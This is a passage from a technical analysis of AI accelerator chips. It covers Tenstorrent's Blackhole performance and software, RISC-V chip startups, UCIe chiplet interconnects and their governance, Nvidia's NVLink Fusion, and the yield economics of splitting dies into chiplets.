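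Memory bandwidth explains most of the gap for a single user. To produce one token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B at 8 bits per weight. The memory on Tenstorrent's Blackhole delivers 512 gigabytes per second, which limits the chip to about 64 tokens per second, and it reached 69% of that limit. Google's TPU has 3.2 times the memory bandwidth and reached a similar share of its own limit, 64%.

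Tenstorrent designed Blackhole to avoid HBM, CoWoS packaging and 3nm wafers, which newcomers struggle to get. The chip instead uses GDDR6, the graphics memory found in gaming cards, which is slower than HBM. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent's Galaxy Blackhole* lists it as a 6-nanometre chip.

With 16 users, the chip reads each weight once for all of them, so arithmetic and software matter more. The TPU was still only about three times as fast on two of the models, but almost six times as fast on Qwen3.5-9B. That model has an unusual design, and the software that runs it on Tenstorrent chips may need more work.

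Tenstorrent's Galaxy data-centre server has 32 Blackhole chips and can do 23 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *Tenstorrent Unveils Next-Gen Servers for Fast Tokens, No Disaggregation Needed* (Ward-Foxton, 2026). Sacra's *Tenstorrent's Developer Acquisition Ladder* prices the server at $110,000 and the cheapest Blackhole card at $999. Each chip has 512 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which gives a Galaxy about 16 terabytes per second, the same as two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, not counting the server.

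By that rough comparison, a Galaxy offers about the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's hardware and around two and a half times the 8-bit arithmetic. It should therefore do best against Nvidia on work that needs a lot of calculation per byte, such as generating video or reading long prompts, and less well at writing long answers for a few users. The comparison favors Tenstorrent in one respect, because the Galaxy's bandwidth is spread over 32 chips that have to exchange results. When Moritz and Dong went from one chip to four, Qwen3-8B ran only 2.65 times as fast. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs also have well over twice the bandwidth of Blackwell.

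Mujtaba reports in *Tenstorrent Vows to 'Crush Everyone' as Galaxy Blackhole Hits 350 Tokens/s* that Tenstorrent promised more than 350 tokens per second on the large model DeepSeek R1 and a fivefold advantage in total cost over Nvidia's GB300. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either claim. *Rewriting TTS Inference Economics* (2026) reports that a speech-generation model cost a quarter as much to run on Tenstorrent hardware as on Nvidia's L40S. That is encouraging for speech, but it doesn't carry over to Nvidia's current data-centre chips, because the L40S dates from 2023 and uses GDDR6 memory.

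### Sales, funding and takeovers

Tenstorrent has had little trouble raising money. In December 2024 it closed a round of over $693 million at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, according to Sacra's *Tenstorrent*. Investors included Hyundai and Baillie Gifford (Fortune, 2024). By 2026 the company had about 1,000 employees and more than $1 billion in total funding, according to GamesBeat's *Tenstorrent enables AI at scale with Tenstorrent Galaxy Blackhole platform*. But it depends on the same foundries as other chip designers. GlobalFoundries made its first chips, and Tenstorrent then turned to TSMC and Samsung.

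Tenstorrent's sales are harder to judge because the company is private and doesn't publish its revenue. Tenstorrent (2026) announced general availability of its Galaxy Blackhole servers in April. A week later, the cloud company Cirrascale added them to its service. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Adds Tenstorrent Galaxy Blackhole to AI Innovation Cloud* (2026) called this Tenstorrent's entry into broad commercial deployment. Tenstorrent reached that stage ten years after its founding, so it can't yet have taken much business from Nvidia.

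Counts of RISC-V cores can make a deployment seem larger than it is. At the RISC-V conference in Shenzhen in October 2026, Tenstorrent's Aniket Saha said the company's computing cluster had about 750,000 RISC-V processing units, according to 东方财富网. A Blackhole chip has 120 × 5 = 600 baby cores, so if Saha was counting those, the cluster has about 1,250 chips, or 39 Galaxy servers.

In June 2026 Qualcomm was reportedly considering buying Tenstorrent for $8–10 billion (Shilov, *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*, 2026). Keller publicly denied it in July (TechNews, *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？*, 2026). Even as a rumour, the price suggests that some people value the company at three or four times its 2024 valuation.

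Larger firms have already bought other RISC-V start-ups. Rivos, founded in 2021, was developing its own GPU, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025). Woodie (2025), in *What Meta's Purchase of Rivos Says About RISC-V*, reports that Rivos had taped out a RISC-V processor compatible with CUDA, so that customers wouldn't have to rewrite their applications. Meta had been one of its biggest customers, a source told Dastin and Hu of Reuters. Meta then agreed to buy the whole company, as Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm on the deal, confirmed that October. Other companies therefore lost a possible supplier before its chip reached the market in any quantity.

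Two months later, Qualcomm bought Ventana, which designed server CPUs, not accelerators. Qualcomm (2025) said that Ventana's engineers would complement its work on its own Oryon CPU cores. Those cores use the Arm instruction set, and Yao, in *Qualcomm's Ventana deal signals push to reduce Arm reliance*, interprets the purchase as a way to depend less on Arm. The companies disclosed no price for either Rivos or Ventana.

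Two other accelerator start-ups failed in 2025. Untether AI, a Canadian company whose latest chip had more than 1,400 RISC-V cores, closed in June, and AMD hired many of its engineers. Esperanto, an American company, wound down its chip business soon afterwards. Esperanto had gone further than Tenstorrent or Meta in its use of RISC-V. Its chip had over a thousand RISC-V cores with their own vector and tensor instructions, so the cores did the AI arithmetic themselves.

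SiFive, a vendor of RISC-V cores, has lasted longer, but on a small scale. Sacra's *Large Customer Pullback Threatens SiFive* puts its 2023 revenue at $38.2 million, from more than 100 paying customers. Sacra considers SiFive's main risk to be large customers cancelling projects or bringing the work in-house, as Intel and Meta have done.

If an open ISA were enough to let many firms compete, several independent RISC-V accelerator companies outside China should have substantial sales by now. Tenstorrent is the main candidate, and it has only just started selling at scale. The largest deployment belongs to Meta, which can spend billions on chips and is its own customer. This record doesn't show that RISC-V was a mistake for the companies that chose it, because AI chip start-ups with their own instruction sets have also struggled. Groq, one of the most successful of those, licensed its technology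 to Nvidia and lost its leaders to it in December 2025.

### Software as the main barrier

Tenstorrent publishes nearly all of its software, so outsiders can see in detail what a new accelerator needs. According to its documentation, customers who want to run a model should rewrite it with Tenstorrent's own library and choose by hand where to put each piece of data. *Programming RISC-V accelerators via Fortran* describes a similar problem in scientific computing. An early Tenstorrent card matched the performance of a 24-core Intel processor using a fifth of the energy, but programmers had to learn a new architecture and substantially rework their code.

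Moritz and Dong wanted existing programs written in PyTorch or JAX (Google's framework for AI models) to run unchanged. They had to make nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's software, changing over 50,000 lines, and write another 15,000 lines of their own. Many of the patches specify small details that existing programs rely on, such as which of two equal values a sorting operation puts first, or what happens when a program refers to a position past the end of a list. On a test suite for an older version of JAX, Tenstorrent's own software passed about 70% of the tests that ran, and theirs passed 94%. With the current version of JAX, Tenstorrent's software crashed on start-up.

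Moritz and Dong also had to make the software fast. When a chatbot writes a reply for one user, much of the data comes in single rows, but Blackhole stores data in tiles of 32 rows. The other 31 are padding, and a simple program wastes time moving them. Starting each small program on the chip also takes time. One model needs more than 1,000 programs per token on four chips. At five microseconds each, starting them would take about 5 of the roughly 22 milliseconds the system spends on each token. Moritz and Dong merged programs and moved only the rows that contained data. On Qwen3.5-9B, this and other tuning raised the speed from 22 to 43 tokens per second on the same chip. The number formats differed slightly, but the comparison suggests that customers using the original software were getting about half the speed the hardware could deliver.

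Krste Asanović's point that getting a program to run on a RISC-V CPU is easier than making it run fast also applies to accelerators. Nvidia's advantage comes largely from many years of tuning software for its GPUs, with help from thousands of outside developers who use them.

Meta's experience was similar, even though PyTorch originated there. The full PyTorch library has more than 540 basic operations. Zhu and colleagues wanted to write them in Triton, a language that lets programmers avoid low-level hardware details, but the existing Triton compiler assumed a GPU. MTIA works so differently that they had to build a new compiler from scratch, a large effort judging by their paper's 43 authors. The new compiler now supplies half of the layers in about 60 types of model that Meta runs in production.

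Meta has an important advantage over a start-up because it knows which models it will run and can port those first. A company that sells chips has to support whatever models its customers bring, and a customer who tries one and finds it slow may not come back. Tenstorrent's strategy reflects this. Sacra interprets its $999 card as a way to get individual developers to start porting models before their employers consider a server. Sacra's *Tenstorrent Targets Sovereign AI Markets* describes Tenstorrent courting governments and regional cloud operators, including in Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, because Nvidia's software is entrenched at the big American cloud companies.

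Qualcomm also seems to have concluded that it needed more than processor designs. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Modular, which makes software for running AI models on different kinds of chip, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Qualcomm gains AI edge with Modular acquisition* (2026).

### CUDA and ROCm on RISC-V hosts

Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would bring CUDA to RISC-V CPUs. According to 东方财富网, SiFive's Matt Langman said at the October 2026 conference that CUDA and AMD's equivalent, ROCm, had been adapted for RISC-V, and that a RISC-V CPU could now act as the host for a GPU. Red Hat has also ported its commercial version of Linux to SiFive's hardware.

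A CUDA program has two parts. One runs on the host CPU, where it reserves memory on the GPU, copies data there and starts the calculations. The other runs on the GPU and does the calculations. Nvidia has made the host part available for RISC-V CPUs, but the GPU part still compiles to Nvidia's own instruction set, so a RISC-V accelerator such as Blackhole can't run CUDA programs.

The port helps companies that design RISC-V server CPUs, because customers can now combine those CPUs with the GPUs they already want. It also helps Nvidia and AMD, whose GPUs can now be used in another kind of server. An AI company that worries about Arm or Intel can switch to a RISC-V host CPU, but it will depend on Nvidia or AMD as much as before for the GPUs, which are the most expensive part.

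### Easier targets and cheaper code

The Tenstorrent results support He Ning's view that newcomers have a better chance in inference than in training. Inference only requires a model to produce an output, while training also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight, storing much more data and synchronizing many chips. Moritz and Dong found several overheads in training that never appear in inference. In one case, common words kept a few parts of the chip busy while the rest sat idle, and spreading the work out cut that step from 238 to about 30 milliseconds.

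Even after such fixes, training uses the hardware less efficiently than inference does. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so their rate of 435 tokens per second per chip on Qwen3-8B is about 21 trillion operations per second. Ward-Foxton's figure for the Galaxy implies a peak of about 720 trillion for each chip with 8-bit numbers, or perhaps 180 trillion with full 16-bit precision, which needs four passes. Training therefore used roughly an eighth of the chip's 16-bit capacity, while inference for one user reached more than two-thirds of the speed the memory allows. The software also can't yet spread a model over several machines, so it can't train a large model from scratch.

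Meta has also bet on inference, designing its MTIA 450 and 500 primarily for it. But inference software is getting more complicated too. Serving a large model now involves splitting it across chips, sharing memory among many users and using a small model to guess several tokens ahead. Ward-Foxton reports Keller's warning that highly specialised inference chips will stop working well when models change. A programmable design like Tenstorrent's avoids some of that risk, although developers still have to write new programs for it.

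AI may increasingly write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on an accelerator. Meta has built two systems for this, TritorX and KernelEvolve. TritorX writes kernels for PyTorch's basic operations and aims for correctness rather than maximum speed. Meta reported in December 2025 that TritorX had produced working kernels for 481 operations on MTIA, which together passed more than 20,000 tests. Those operations make up most of PyTorch's library, and start-ups lack the staff for such tedious work. KernelEvolve works on speed, and Meta says that it has cut the time to develop an optimised kernel from weeks to hours.

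AI seems to reduce the work of porting, at least for a company with good tests and engineers who know the chip. It should also help with tuning, since a program can automatically measure a kernel's speed and try again. Nvidia can use the same methods to make its own software faster, but a newcomer has more to gain because it has most of the work still to do. If this continues, the software barrier could shrink considerably within a few years.

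## How UCIe connects chiplets

The lithography machines that print circuits onto a wafer can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die. The largest accelerator dies already fill nearly all of that area. To build a bigger chip, a designer has to put several dies in one package and connect them closely enough that software can treat them as one. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU joins two dies this way using a private link, while UCIe is a shared design for such links.

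*Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives three other reasons to split a chip: small dies are less likely to contain a defect, a designer can make each die on the manufacturing process that suits it, and one finished die can go into several products. Debendra Das Sharma is a senior fellow at Intel and was then chairman of the UCIe Consortium, which develops the standard. These gains require a common standard only when the dies come from different companies.

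### Three layers

The bottom layer of UCIe is the physical layer, or PHY, the circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals. It groups lanes, each with one wire for sending and one for receiving, into modules of 16 or 64. A clock signal travels next to the data and sets when the receiver reads each bit. Advanced packages also have spare wires that the PHY can use if another wire is broken. A separate, much slower channel called the sideband carries set-up and management messages.

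The die-to-die adapter sits above the PHY. It detects errors and resends damaged data, switches the link in and out of sleep, and exchanges messages with the adapter on the other die to set how the two will communicate. If two protocols share the link, the adapter also controls which one sends data next.

The protocol layer at the top defines what the data means, such as "read this memory address". UCIe has ready-made mappings for PCIe and for CXL (Compute Express Link), a related standard that lets processors and accelerators share memory without keeping conflicting copies. Designers can instead use the streaming option to carry another protocol, such as one of Arm's or a proprietary one.

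In UCIe, "streaming" is a choice of protocol, while "raw" is a data format in which the adapter adds no error protection. According to the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023), the protocol layer has to find and correct errors itself in raw format. UCIe 1.0 allowed streaming protocols only in this format, but UCIe 1.1 also let them use the adapter's error handling. Two compute dies from the same company would probably use streaming, since the networks inside accelerators rarely use PCIe.

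UCIe also defines the connections between its own layers. A company can therefore buy a PHY from one vendor and combine it with an adapter from another, or write the adapter in-house. The PHY is harder to develop because it is partly analogue and the vendor has to redo it for each manufacturing process. Export controls can also affect who may supply a PHY to a Chinese designer.

### One packet from die to die

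Suppose a compute die needs to send 240 bytes of results to its neighbour over one 64-lane module running at 32 GT/s (gigatransfers per second). At that rate, each lane carries 32 billion bits per second in each direction.

The link has to be ready first. When the chip powers up, the two PHYs find each other over the sideband. They exchange test patterns at 4 GT/s, replace any broken wires with spares, adjust their timing and move up to full speed. The adapters then tell each other which protocols and formats they support and settle on one. After that, the 240 bytes travel like this:

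1. The protocol layer on the sending die passes the data to the adapter.
2. The adapter adds 16 bytes, which hold a header and a checksum called a CRC (cyclic redundancy check). The result is a 256-byte unit called a flit. The adapter keeps a copy in case it has to resend it.
3. The PHY scrambles the bits, to avoid long runs of zeros or ones that would make the signal harder to read, and spreads the flit over the 64 lanes. Each lane carries 4 bytes, or 32 bits, so the whole flit takes one nanosecond to send.
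4. The receiving PHY reads the bits in time with the incoming clock, unscrambles them and puts the flit back together.
5. The receiving adapter calculates the checksum again. If it matches, the adapter passes the 240 bytes up to its protocol layer and confirms that they have arrived. If it doesn't match, the adapter discards the flit and asks for another copy.

Synopsys' *Enabling Industry NoC Interconnects with UCIe IP* lists several flit formats that carry different shares of useful data. The format described above carries 240 bytes of data in a 256-byte flit, or 93.75%. Another carries 250 bytes, and a third carries 236.

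Errors are rare enough that resending flits uses a negligible part of the bandwidth. UCIe allows one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ at 48 GT/s, so a 64-lane module would have an error about once every five minutes in each direction. At 64 GT/s the limit is a thousand times looser, one in 10¹², which allows about four errors a second among two billion flits. In an article that Design & Reuse reposted, Das Sharma defended the looser limit on the grounds that PCIe and USB already work with similar or higher error rates. However, a design that uses raw format at 64 GT/s has to supply its own protection, because several errors a second would soon corrupt a long calculation.

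### Standard and advanced packaging

Two dies can sit side by side on an ordinary package substrate, the small circuit board underneath a chip. UCIe calls this a standard package. An advanced package puts a piece of silicon with much finer wiring underneath them, as TSMC's CoWoS does, or a small silicon bridge under the gap, as Intel's EMIB does. The die connects to whatever lies below it through tiny solder bumps, and their spacing largely determines how much data can cross. Das Sharma's slides give these figures, some of which are design targets and not measurements:

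| | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes per module | 16 | 64 |
| Bump spacing | 100–130 micrometres | 25–55 micrometres |
| Reach | Under 25 mm | Under 2 mm |
| Energy per bit at 32 GT/s | 0.75 picojoules | 0.3 picojoules |
| Energy per bit at 64 GT/s | 0.75 picojoules | 0.5 picojoules |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge at 32 GT/s | 224 GB/s | 1,317 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge at 64 GT/s | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |

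The bandwidth figures are based on bumps 110 micrometres apart on a standard package and 45 on an advanced one. The closer spacing fits about six times as many bumps into the same area. Bandwidth at 32 GT/s is also about six times as high, so nearly all of the advantage comes from having more wires.

Designers care about bandwidth per millimetre because space along the edge of a die, which engineers call the shoreline, is scarce. Connections to memory, the network and neighbouring dies all have to fit along it. Das Sharma said that many AI chips are limited by their shoreline, and that the consortium doubled the speed of each lane for this reason.

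Standard packaging is cheaper, and a newcomer who uses it doesn't have to wait for CoWoS capacity. Ten millimetres of chiplet edge at 64 GT/s would carry 1.85 TB/s in each direction, over three times the memory bandwidth of Tenstorrent's Blackhole. That may well be enough for a mid-range accelerator.

### Matching the link inside Blackwell

Nvidia says the link between Blackwell's two dies has a bandwidth of 10 TB/s. A rival building a similar chip with UCIe would need to know how many modules it takes to match that bandwidth and whether they fit along the edge of the die.

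Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0*, written by Synopsys, reports that UCIe 1.1 had modules of 16 and 64 lanes, and that version 2.0 added an eight-lane module for standard packages. Das Sharma's slides pair the 64-lane module with advanced packaging. At 32 GT/s, that module carries 64 × 32 = 2,048 gigabits per second, or 256 GB/s, in each direction, and at 64 GT/s it carries 512 GB/s.

Under the specification, this module is 388.8 micrometres wide when its bumps are 45 micrometres apart. The consortium's figure of 1,317 GB/s per millimetre in the table counts traffic in both directions, since it equals the module's combined 512 GB/s (256 GB/s each way) divided by that width. Nvidia normally counts both directions too when it advertises link speeds, so "10 TB/s" more likely means 5 TB/s each way, but the table below covers both readings.

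| Meaning of 10 TB/s | At 32 GT/s | At 64 GT/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 TB/s each way | 20 modules, 7.8 mm | 10 modules, 3.9 mm |
| 10 TB/s each way | 40 modules, 15.6 mm | 20 modules, 7.8 mm |

These are raw figures. With the 16 bytes of overhead in every flit, 5 TB/s of actual data each way would take 21 modules at the lower speed or 11 at the higher one. UCIe combines at most four modules into one link, so the designer would also have to split the traffic across several links.

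All of these would fit. The shorter side of the largest printable die is 26 mm, and 20 modules would take up less than a third of it. The power needed is also small. Moving 10 TB/s, or 80 trillion bits per second, takes 24 watts at 0.3 picojoules per bit and 40 watts at 0.5, while a Blackwell GPU uses around 1,000 watts in total. The faster lanes need half as much edge but use two-thirds more power.

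On a standard package, the link would need about 45 mm of edge at 32 GT/s, more than either side of the largest die. At 64 GT/s it would need 27 mm, which barely fits along the long side and leaves little room there for anything else. A company that wants to copy Blackwell's construction therefore needs advanced packaging whichever link it chooses, so a free specification does not relieve the shortage of CoWoS capacity.

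The calculation suggests that UCIe's specified speed doesn't hold newcomers back. A PHY still has to reach those targets on a real manufacturing process, and 10 TB/s between two dies is useful only if the network inside each die can carry that much data.

### From version 1.0 to 4.0

Intel wrote the first version of UCIe and donated it to the group that became the UCIe Consortium. The fifth version came out on 12 November 2026. Each version works with all the earlier ones, according to the consortium's *Specifications*, which also lists what each version added.

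| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2022 | Speeds up to 32 GT/s, with PCIe, CXL and raw streaming |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | Error handling for streaming, health monitoring for cars, cheaper bump layouts |
| 2.0 | August 2024 | Dies stacked on top of each other, common methods for testing and management |
| 3.0 | August 2025 | 48 and 64 GT/s, longer sideband, shared start-up and shutdown methods |
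| 4.0 | November 2026 | A link for memory, lower power, protection against tampering |

Stacking, the main new feature of version 2.0, gets around the shoreline problem because the whole face of a die can carry connections. Halving the distance between bumps fits four times as many in the same area. The target is 4,000 GB/s per square millimetre at a spacing of 9 micrometres, and 300,000 at 1 micrometre. The lanes run at no more than 4 GT/s because, according to the abstract of a 2024 *Nature Electronics* paper by Das Sharma and colleagues, running the wires more slowly saves the most power as the spacing shrinks, the opposite of what engineers are used to with conventional links. The wires are so short and numerous that UCIe drops the adapter for stacked dies.

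Much of version 3.0 deals with packages that combine dies from several vendors. Each die may have its own temperature limit and sensors, so the specification adds a shared wire on which any die can signal all the others to slow down or shut off. It also lets one die load the start-up code for the rest, so they don't each need their own flash memory. Version 3.0 also adds continuous transmission, mainly for signal-processing chips. According to the UCIe Consortium, this lets the link run at exactly the rate at which such a chip produces data, without an extra clock circuit that would disturb sensitive analogue parts.

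Version 4.0 could matter more for accelerators. According to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*, it defines a standard link between a processor and the logic die of a memory stack, with about 2.5 TB/s per millimetre of edge. The existing advanced-package link already offers that bandwidth at 64 GT/s after overhead (2,634 × 93.75% ≈ 2,470 GB/s), so the new link's novelty is its memory protocol rather than faster wiring. One HBM4 stack delivers around 2 TB/s, which the new link could carry over a millimetre or two of edge, while HBM's own interface takes up several times as much. If memory makers adopt the link, designers could fit more memory around a die and perhaps switch supplier more easily, though they would still buy the memory dies from the same three companies.

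The new version also improves the weakest figure in the packaging table. On standard packages, going from 32 to 64 GT/s had raised bandwidth per millimetre by only 65%, because the faster modules are wider. A new bump layout adds about 20%, so the bandwidth per millimetre nearly doubles overall. An optional low-power mode raises energy efficiency at 64 GT/s by 30–80%. One die can now also check cryptographically that the others are in the state they report, which is useful to a company that puts an unfamiliar supplier's chiplet next to its own.

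Products take years to support new UCIe versions. AMD (2026) lists UCIe 1.1 support on some of its Versal RF chips as of August 2026, three years after that version came out. Accelerators with the version 4.0 memory link are therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

### Bunch of Wires

Before UCIe, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centres, developed an open chiplet link called Bunch of Wires (BoW). It is simpler than UCIe and mainly specifies the physical layer, in slices of 16 data wires plus a clock, leaving the designer to choose the layers above. BoW suits older manufacturing processes and cheap packages, and anyone can download and implement the specification without joining an organisation. The companies that contributed to it promise not to charge for the patents it requires.

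In these respects BoW is the more open of the two, and AI start-ups have used it. The American company d-Matrix, which makes inference chips, announced a chiplet platform based on BoW in 2023. But because BoW is simpler, two companies can both follow it and still have to agree on error handling, start-up and the meaning of the data before their dies can work together. UCIe covers all of these, and most of the big chipmakers back it. A company that designs both ends of the link loses little by choosing BoW, but one that hopes to sell its chiplets to companies it hasn't worked with would be better off with UCIe. Some vendors sell PHYs for both. One of them, Blue Cheetah, has belonged to Tenstorrent since 2025.

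### Nvidia's own links

Nvidia uses three proprietary links for different distances. A 10 TB/s link joins the two halves of one GPU. NVLink-C2C ("chip to chip") joins a GPU to a CPU and carries 900 GB/s, counting both directions, in Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell. It lets the CPU and GPU use each other's memory directly, much as CXL does, but it is considerably faster than CXL over a PCIe slot. NVLink connects many GPUs in a rack through Nvidia's own switch chips.

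Nvidia has sat on the UCIe board since 2022, so it is not entirely opposed to the standard. *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board* (Trader, 2022) reports that Jensen Huang planned to use UCIe for "semi-custom" chips, which connect a customer's own silicon to Nvidia's CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia would keep NVLink for its own products.

That plan became NVLink Fusion, which Nvidia announced in May 2025. Fusion lets other companies attach their chips to NVLink in two ways. A company with its own CPU can license the NVLink-C2C circuit and connect the CPU to Nvidia's GPUs. A company with its own accelerator gets a bridge chiplet from Nvidia and places it next to the accelerator die. The bridge chiplet has UCIe on one side and NVLink on the other.

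Fujitsu and Qualcomm joined NVLink Fusion at its launch as CPU makers. So did Synopsys, Cadence, and three companies that design chips for others: MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip. Intel agreed in September 2025 to build x86 CPUs with NVLink as part of a deal in which Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel, and Arm followed in November. Amazon said in December that its Trainium4 accelerator would support NVLink Fusion. SiFive announced in January 2026 that it would bring NVLink to its RISC-V designs.

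Nvidia decides who may take part in Fusion, does not publish the full specification or the price, and offers Fusion for systems that contain at least some Nvidia silicon, which can be GPUs, CPUs or switches. This can still be a good deal for a customer such as Amazon, which gets a fast network that already works and keeps its own accelerator. But a designer who relies on Fusion gives Nvidia the same power to refuse access that Arm or an EDA vendor has.

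Although UCIe is an open standard, it has become one of the ways to connect chips to Nvidia's closed NVLink network. It could also help designers switch to UALink, an open alternative that Nvidia's competitors are developing for connecting accelerators in a rack. StorageNewsletter reports that UALink's chiplet specification complies with UCIe 3.0 and that anyone can download the UALink specifications. In principle, an accelerator with a UCIe port at its edge could therefore use either an NVLink bridge or a UALink chiplet without a new compute die, which would give its designer some bargaining power.

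### How open UCIe is

RISC-V lets anyone copy and change its manual but offers no protection against patents. UCIe does nearly the reverse.

The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Specification 1.0* is available immediately as a free evaluation copy to anyone who accepts an agreement dated 10 November 2026. The consortium sends later specifications on request. Readers may study the document for their own non-commercial evaluation, but they may not share it, change it or put any of it into an AI tool. The agreement gives them no right to build anything from the specification. A company that implements UCIe without joining the consortium does so at its own risk and must obtain any patent licences itself.

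The UCIe Consortium's *Participation Agreement* requires members and their affiliates to follow the consortium's intellectual property policy, which lowers members' risk of being sued over patents. The policy can't bind patent owners who have never joined, so they could still sue a member.

When the consortium set its fees in 2022, adopters, the cheapest membership level, paid $5,000 for the first year and $2,500 a year after that. They see only finished specifications. Contributors paid $20,000 and then $10,000 a year, which also lets them read intermediate versions and join the working groups that write them. These fees are small compared with the price of a set of masks. The difference in access may matter more, because a contributor can start designing for a new version months before an adopter sees it.

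The companies on the board make up the top membership level, promoter, and the UCIe Consortium's *Become A Member* invites applications only for the two lower levels. Ten companies founded the group: AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Samsung, TSMC and the Taiwanese packaging firm ASE. Nvidia and Alibaba won seats in 2022. Trader reports that the consortium then fixed the board for four years to keep it stable, and the same twelve companies still led the consortium when it released version 3.0 in August 2025. Das Sharma's slides describe yearly elections in which contributors can compete for half of the seats, so a smaller company could eventually get one. Until then, the established chipmakers and their largest customers set the direction of the standard.

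Seven of the twelve companies on the UCIe Consortium's board are American, and one, Alibaba, is Chinese. Chinese organisations hold a much larger share of the seats on RISC-V International's technical steering committee. Alibaba's board seat lets it see new work early and take part in discussions, but gives it little power over the consortium's direction.

Other Chinese companies take part at the lower membership levels. *Updates on UCIe Technology* (Das Sharma, 2024) lists the phone-chip designer Unisoc, the IP vendor VeriSilicon, the server maker xFusion, the packaging company Tongfu, the EDA firm Xpeedic and two memory companies, Xi'an UniIC and Zhejiang Zentel. All seven were still listed a year later (UCIe Consortium, 2025). Together they cover most of the steps in making a multi-die chip, but none of them is a foundry.

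Chinese members have a less secure position in UCIe than in RISC-V. Unlike RISC-V International, which is based in Switzerland, the UCIe Consortium is a Delaware corporation subject to American law. If the US government made the consortium expel its Chinese members, they would still know how the published versions work, but they could lose access to new drafts and probably the patent protection for later versions. They could then fall back on link standards that Chinese companies and institutes have drawn up.

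## Why buying chiplets from different vendors is still hard

Chiplets could save a new accelerator company money because small dies waste less silicon than one large die, and because the company could buy some dies ready-made instead of designing them all. AMD already saves silicon this way, but it designs its own dies and connects them with proprietary links. Buying dies requires a market in which chiplets from independent vendors work together, and so far that market consists mostly of memory.

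### How much silicon small dies save

Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, and a single one can ruin a die. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is Y = exp(−D·A), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. At D = 0.1, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that lithography machines can print, averages 0.8 defects, so its yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. A 200 mm² die averages 0.2 defects and has a yield of about 82%.

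The company therefore has to make 800 ÷ 0.449 ≈ 1,780 mm² of silicon for each large die that works. If it builds the same product from four small dies and discards the bad ones, it needs only 977 mm², plus extra area for the links between the dies, assumed here to be 10%. The last row of the table also assumes that 2% of dies, large or small, pass their tests but then turn out to be faulty or fail in assembly.

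| | One die, D = 0.1 | Four dies, D = 0.1 | One die, D = 0.5 | Four dies, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of each die | 45% | 82% | 1.8% | 37% |
| Silicon per good product | 1,780 mm² | 977 mm² | 43,700 mm² | 2,175 mm² |
| With link area | 1,780 mm² | 1,097 mm² | 43,700 mm² | 2,644 mm² |
| With link area and late failures | 1,817 mm² | 1,189 mm² | 44,600 mm² | 2,866 mm² |

At D = 0.1 the saving shrinks from 45% to 35%, or about 630 mm² of silicon. That silicon is worth around $180 if a 3nm wafer costs $20,000, as press reports have suggested. This is small compared with the accelerator's price of tens of thousands of dollars, although a company that can't get enough 3nm wafers would also value the extra output.

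A defect density of D = 0.5 would indicate a new or troubled process. A wafer has room for about 65 of the large dies, and on average only one would work. At that yield, the chip would be a viable product only if it were split into smaller dies, which helps explain why splitting appeals to Chinese companies with less mature manufacturing.

The formula exaggerates the difference because real defects tend to cluster, leaving some dies with several and others with none. *Floorplet* (2023) describes a widely used alternative, the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + D·A/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3, the large die's yield at D = 0.5 is 8% instead of 2%. GPU designers also save many defective dies. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing units, but the product uses at most 132 of them, so a die with a faulty unit can still be used.

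Packaging costs offset part of the saving from splitting a chip into chiplets. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model, estimates that defects account for more than half of the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² die at 5nm, so splitting such a die saves money. At the older 14nm generation, better yield saves up to 35%, but the links and packaging add more than 25% on an ordinary package and more than 50% on one with a silicon layer under the dies. An accelerator with HBM usually needs that layer anyway, so splitting it adds less to the cost. Cutting a chip into many pieces also gains little, since going from three chiplets to five saves less than another 10% in defect costs and raises the overhead.

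This assumes that the company finds the bad dies before assembly. If it joined four untested dies, the chance that all four worked would be 0.819⁴, or 45%, the same as the yield of the single large die. If any die failed, the company would also lose the package and any HBM in it. A company can decide how thoroughly to test the dies it designs, but it has to rely on the vendor's testing for the dies it buys.

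### Designing one die and buying the rest

A newcomer with a good idea for a matrix engine would ideally design only the compute die. It would buy an I/O die, which connects the package to the host CPU and the network, and perhaps a die that controls the memory.

Estimates of what a whole chip costs to design vary widely. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated about $540 million for a complex 5nm chip, later about $450 million, and about $725 million for a 2nm chip. The firm includes software in these totals and assumes a lot of new work. Start-ups manage with less. For example, d-Matrix had raised a total of about $160 million when it launched its 6nm Corsair accelerator in 2024.

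As a rough illustration, suppose a newcomer spends $500 million developing an accelerator, including $200 million on software. If a quarter to a third of the remaining $300 million goes into parts it could buy as chiplets, buying them would save $75–100 million, or 15–20% of the total, before paying the vendors. Those proportions are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for buying chiplets to remove most of the cost. The newcomer would still have to write the software and design the compute die, which is the hardest part.

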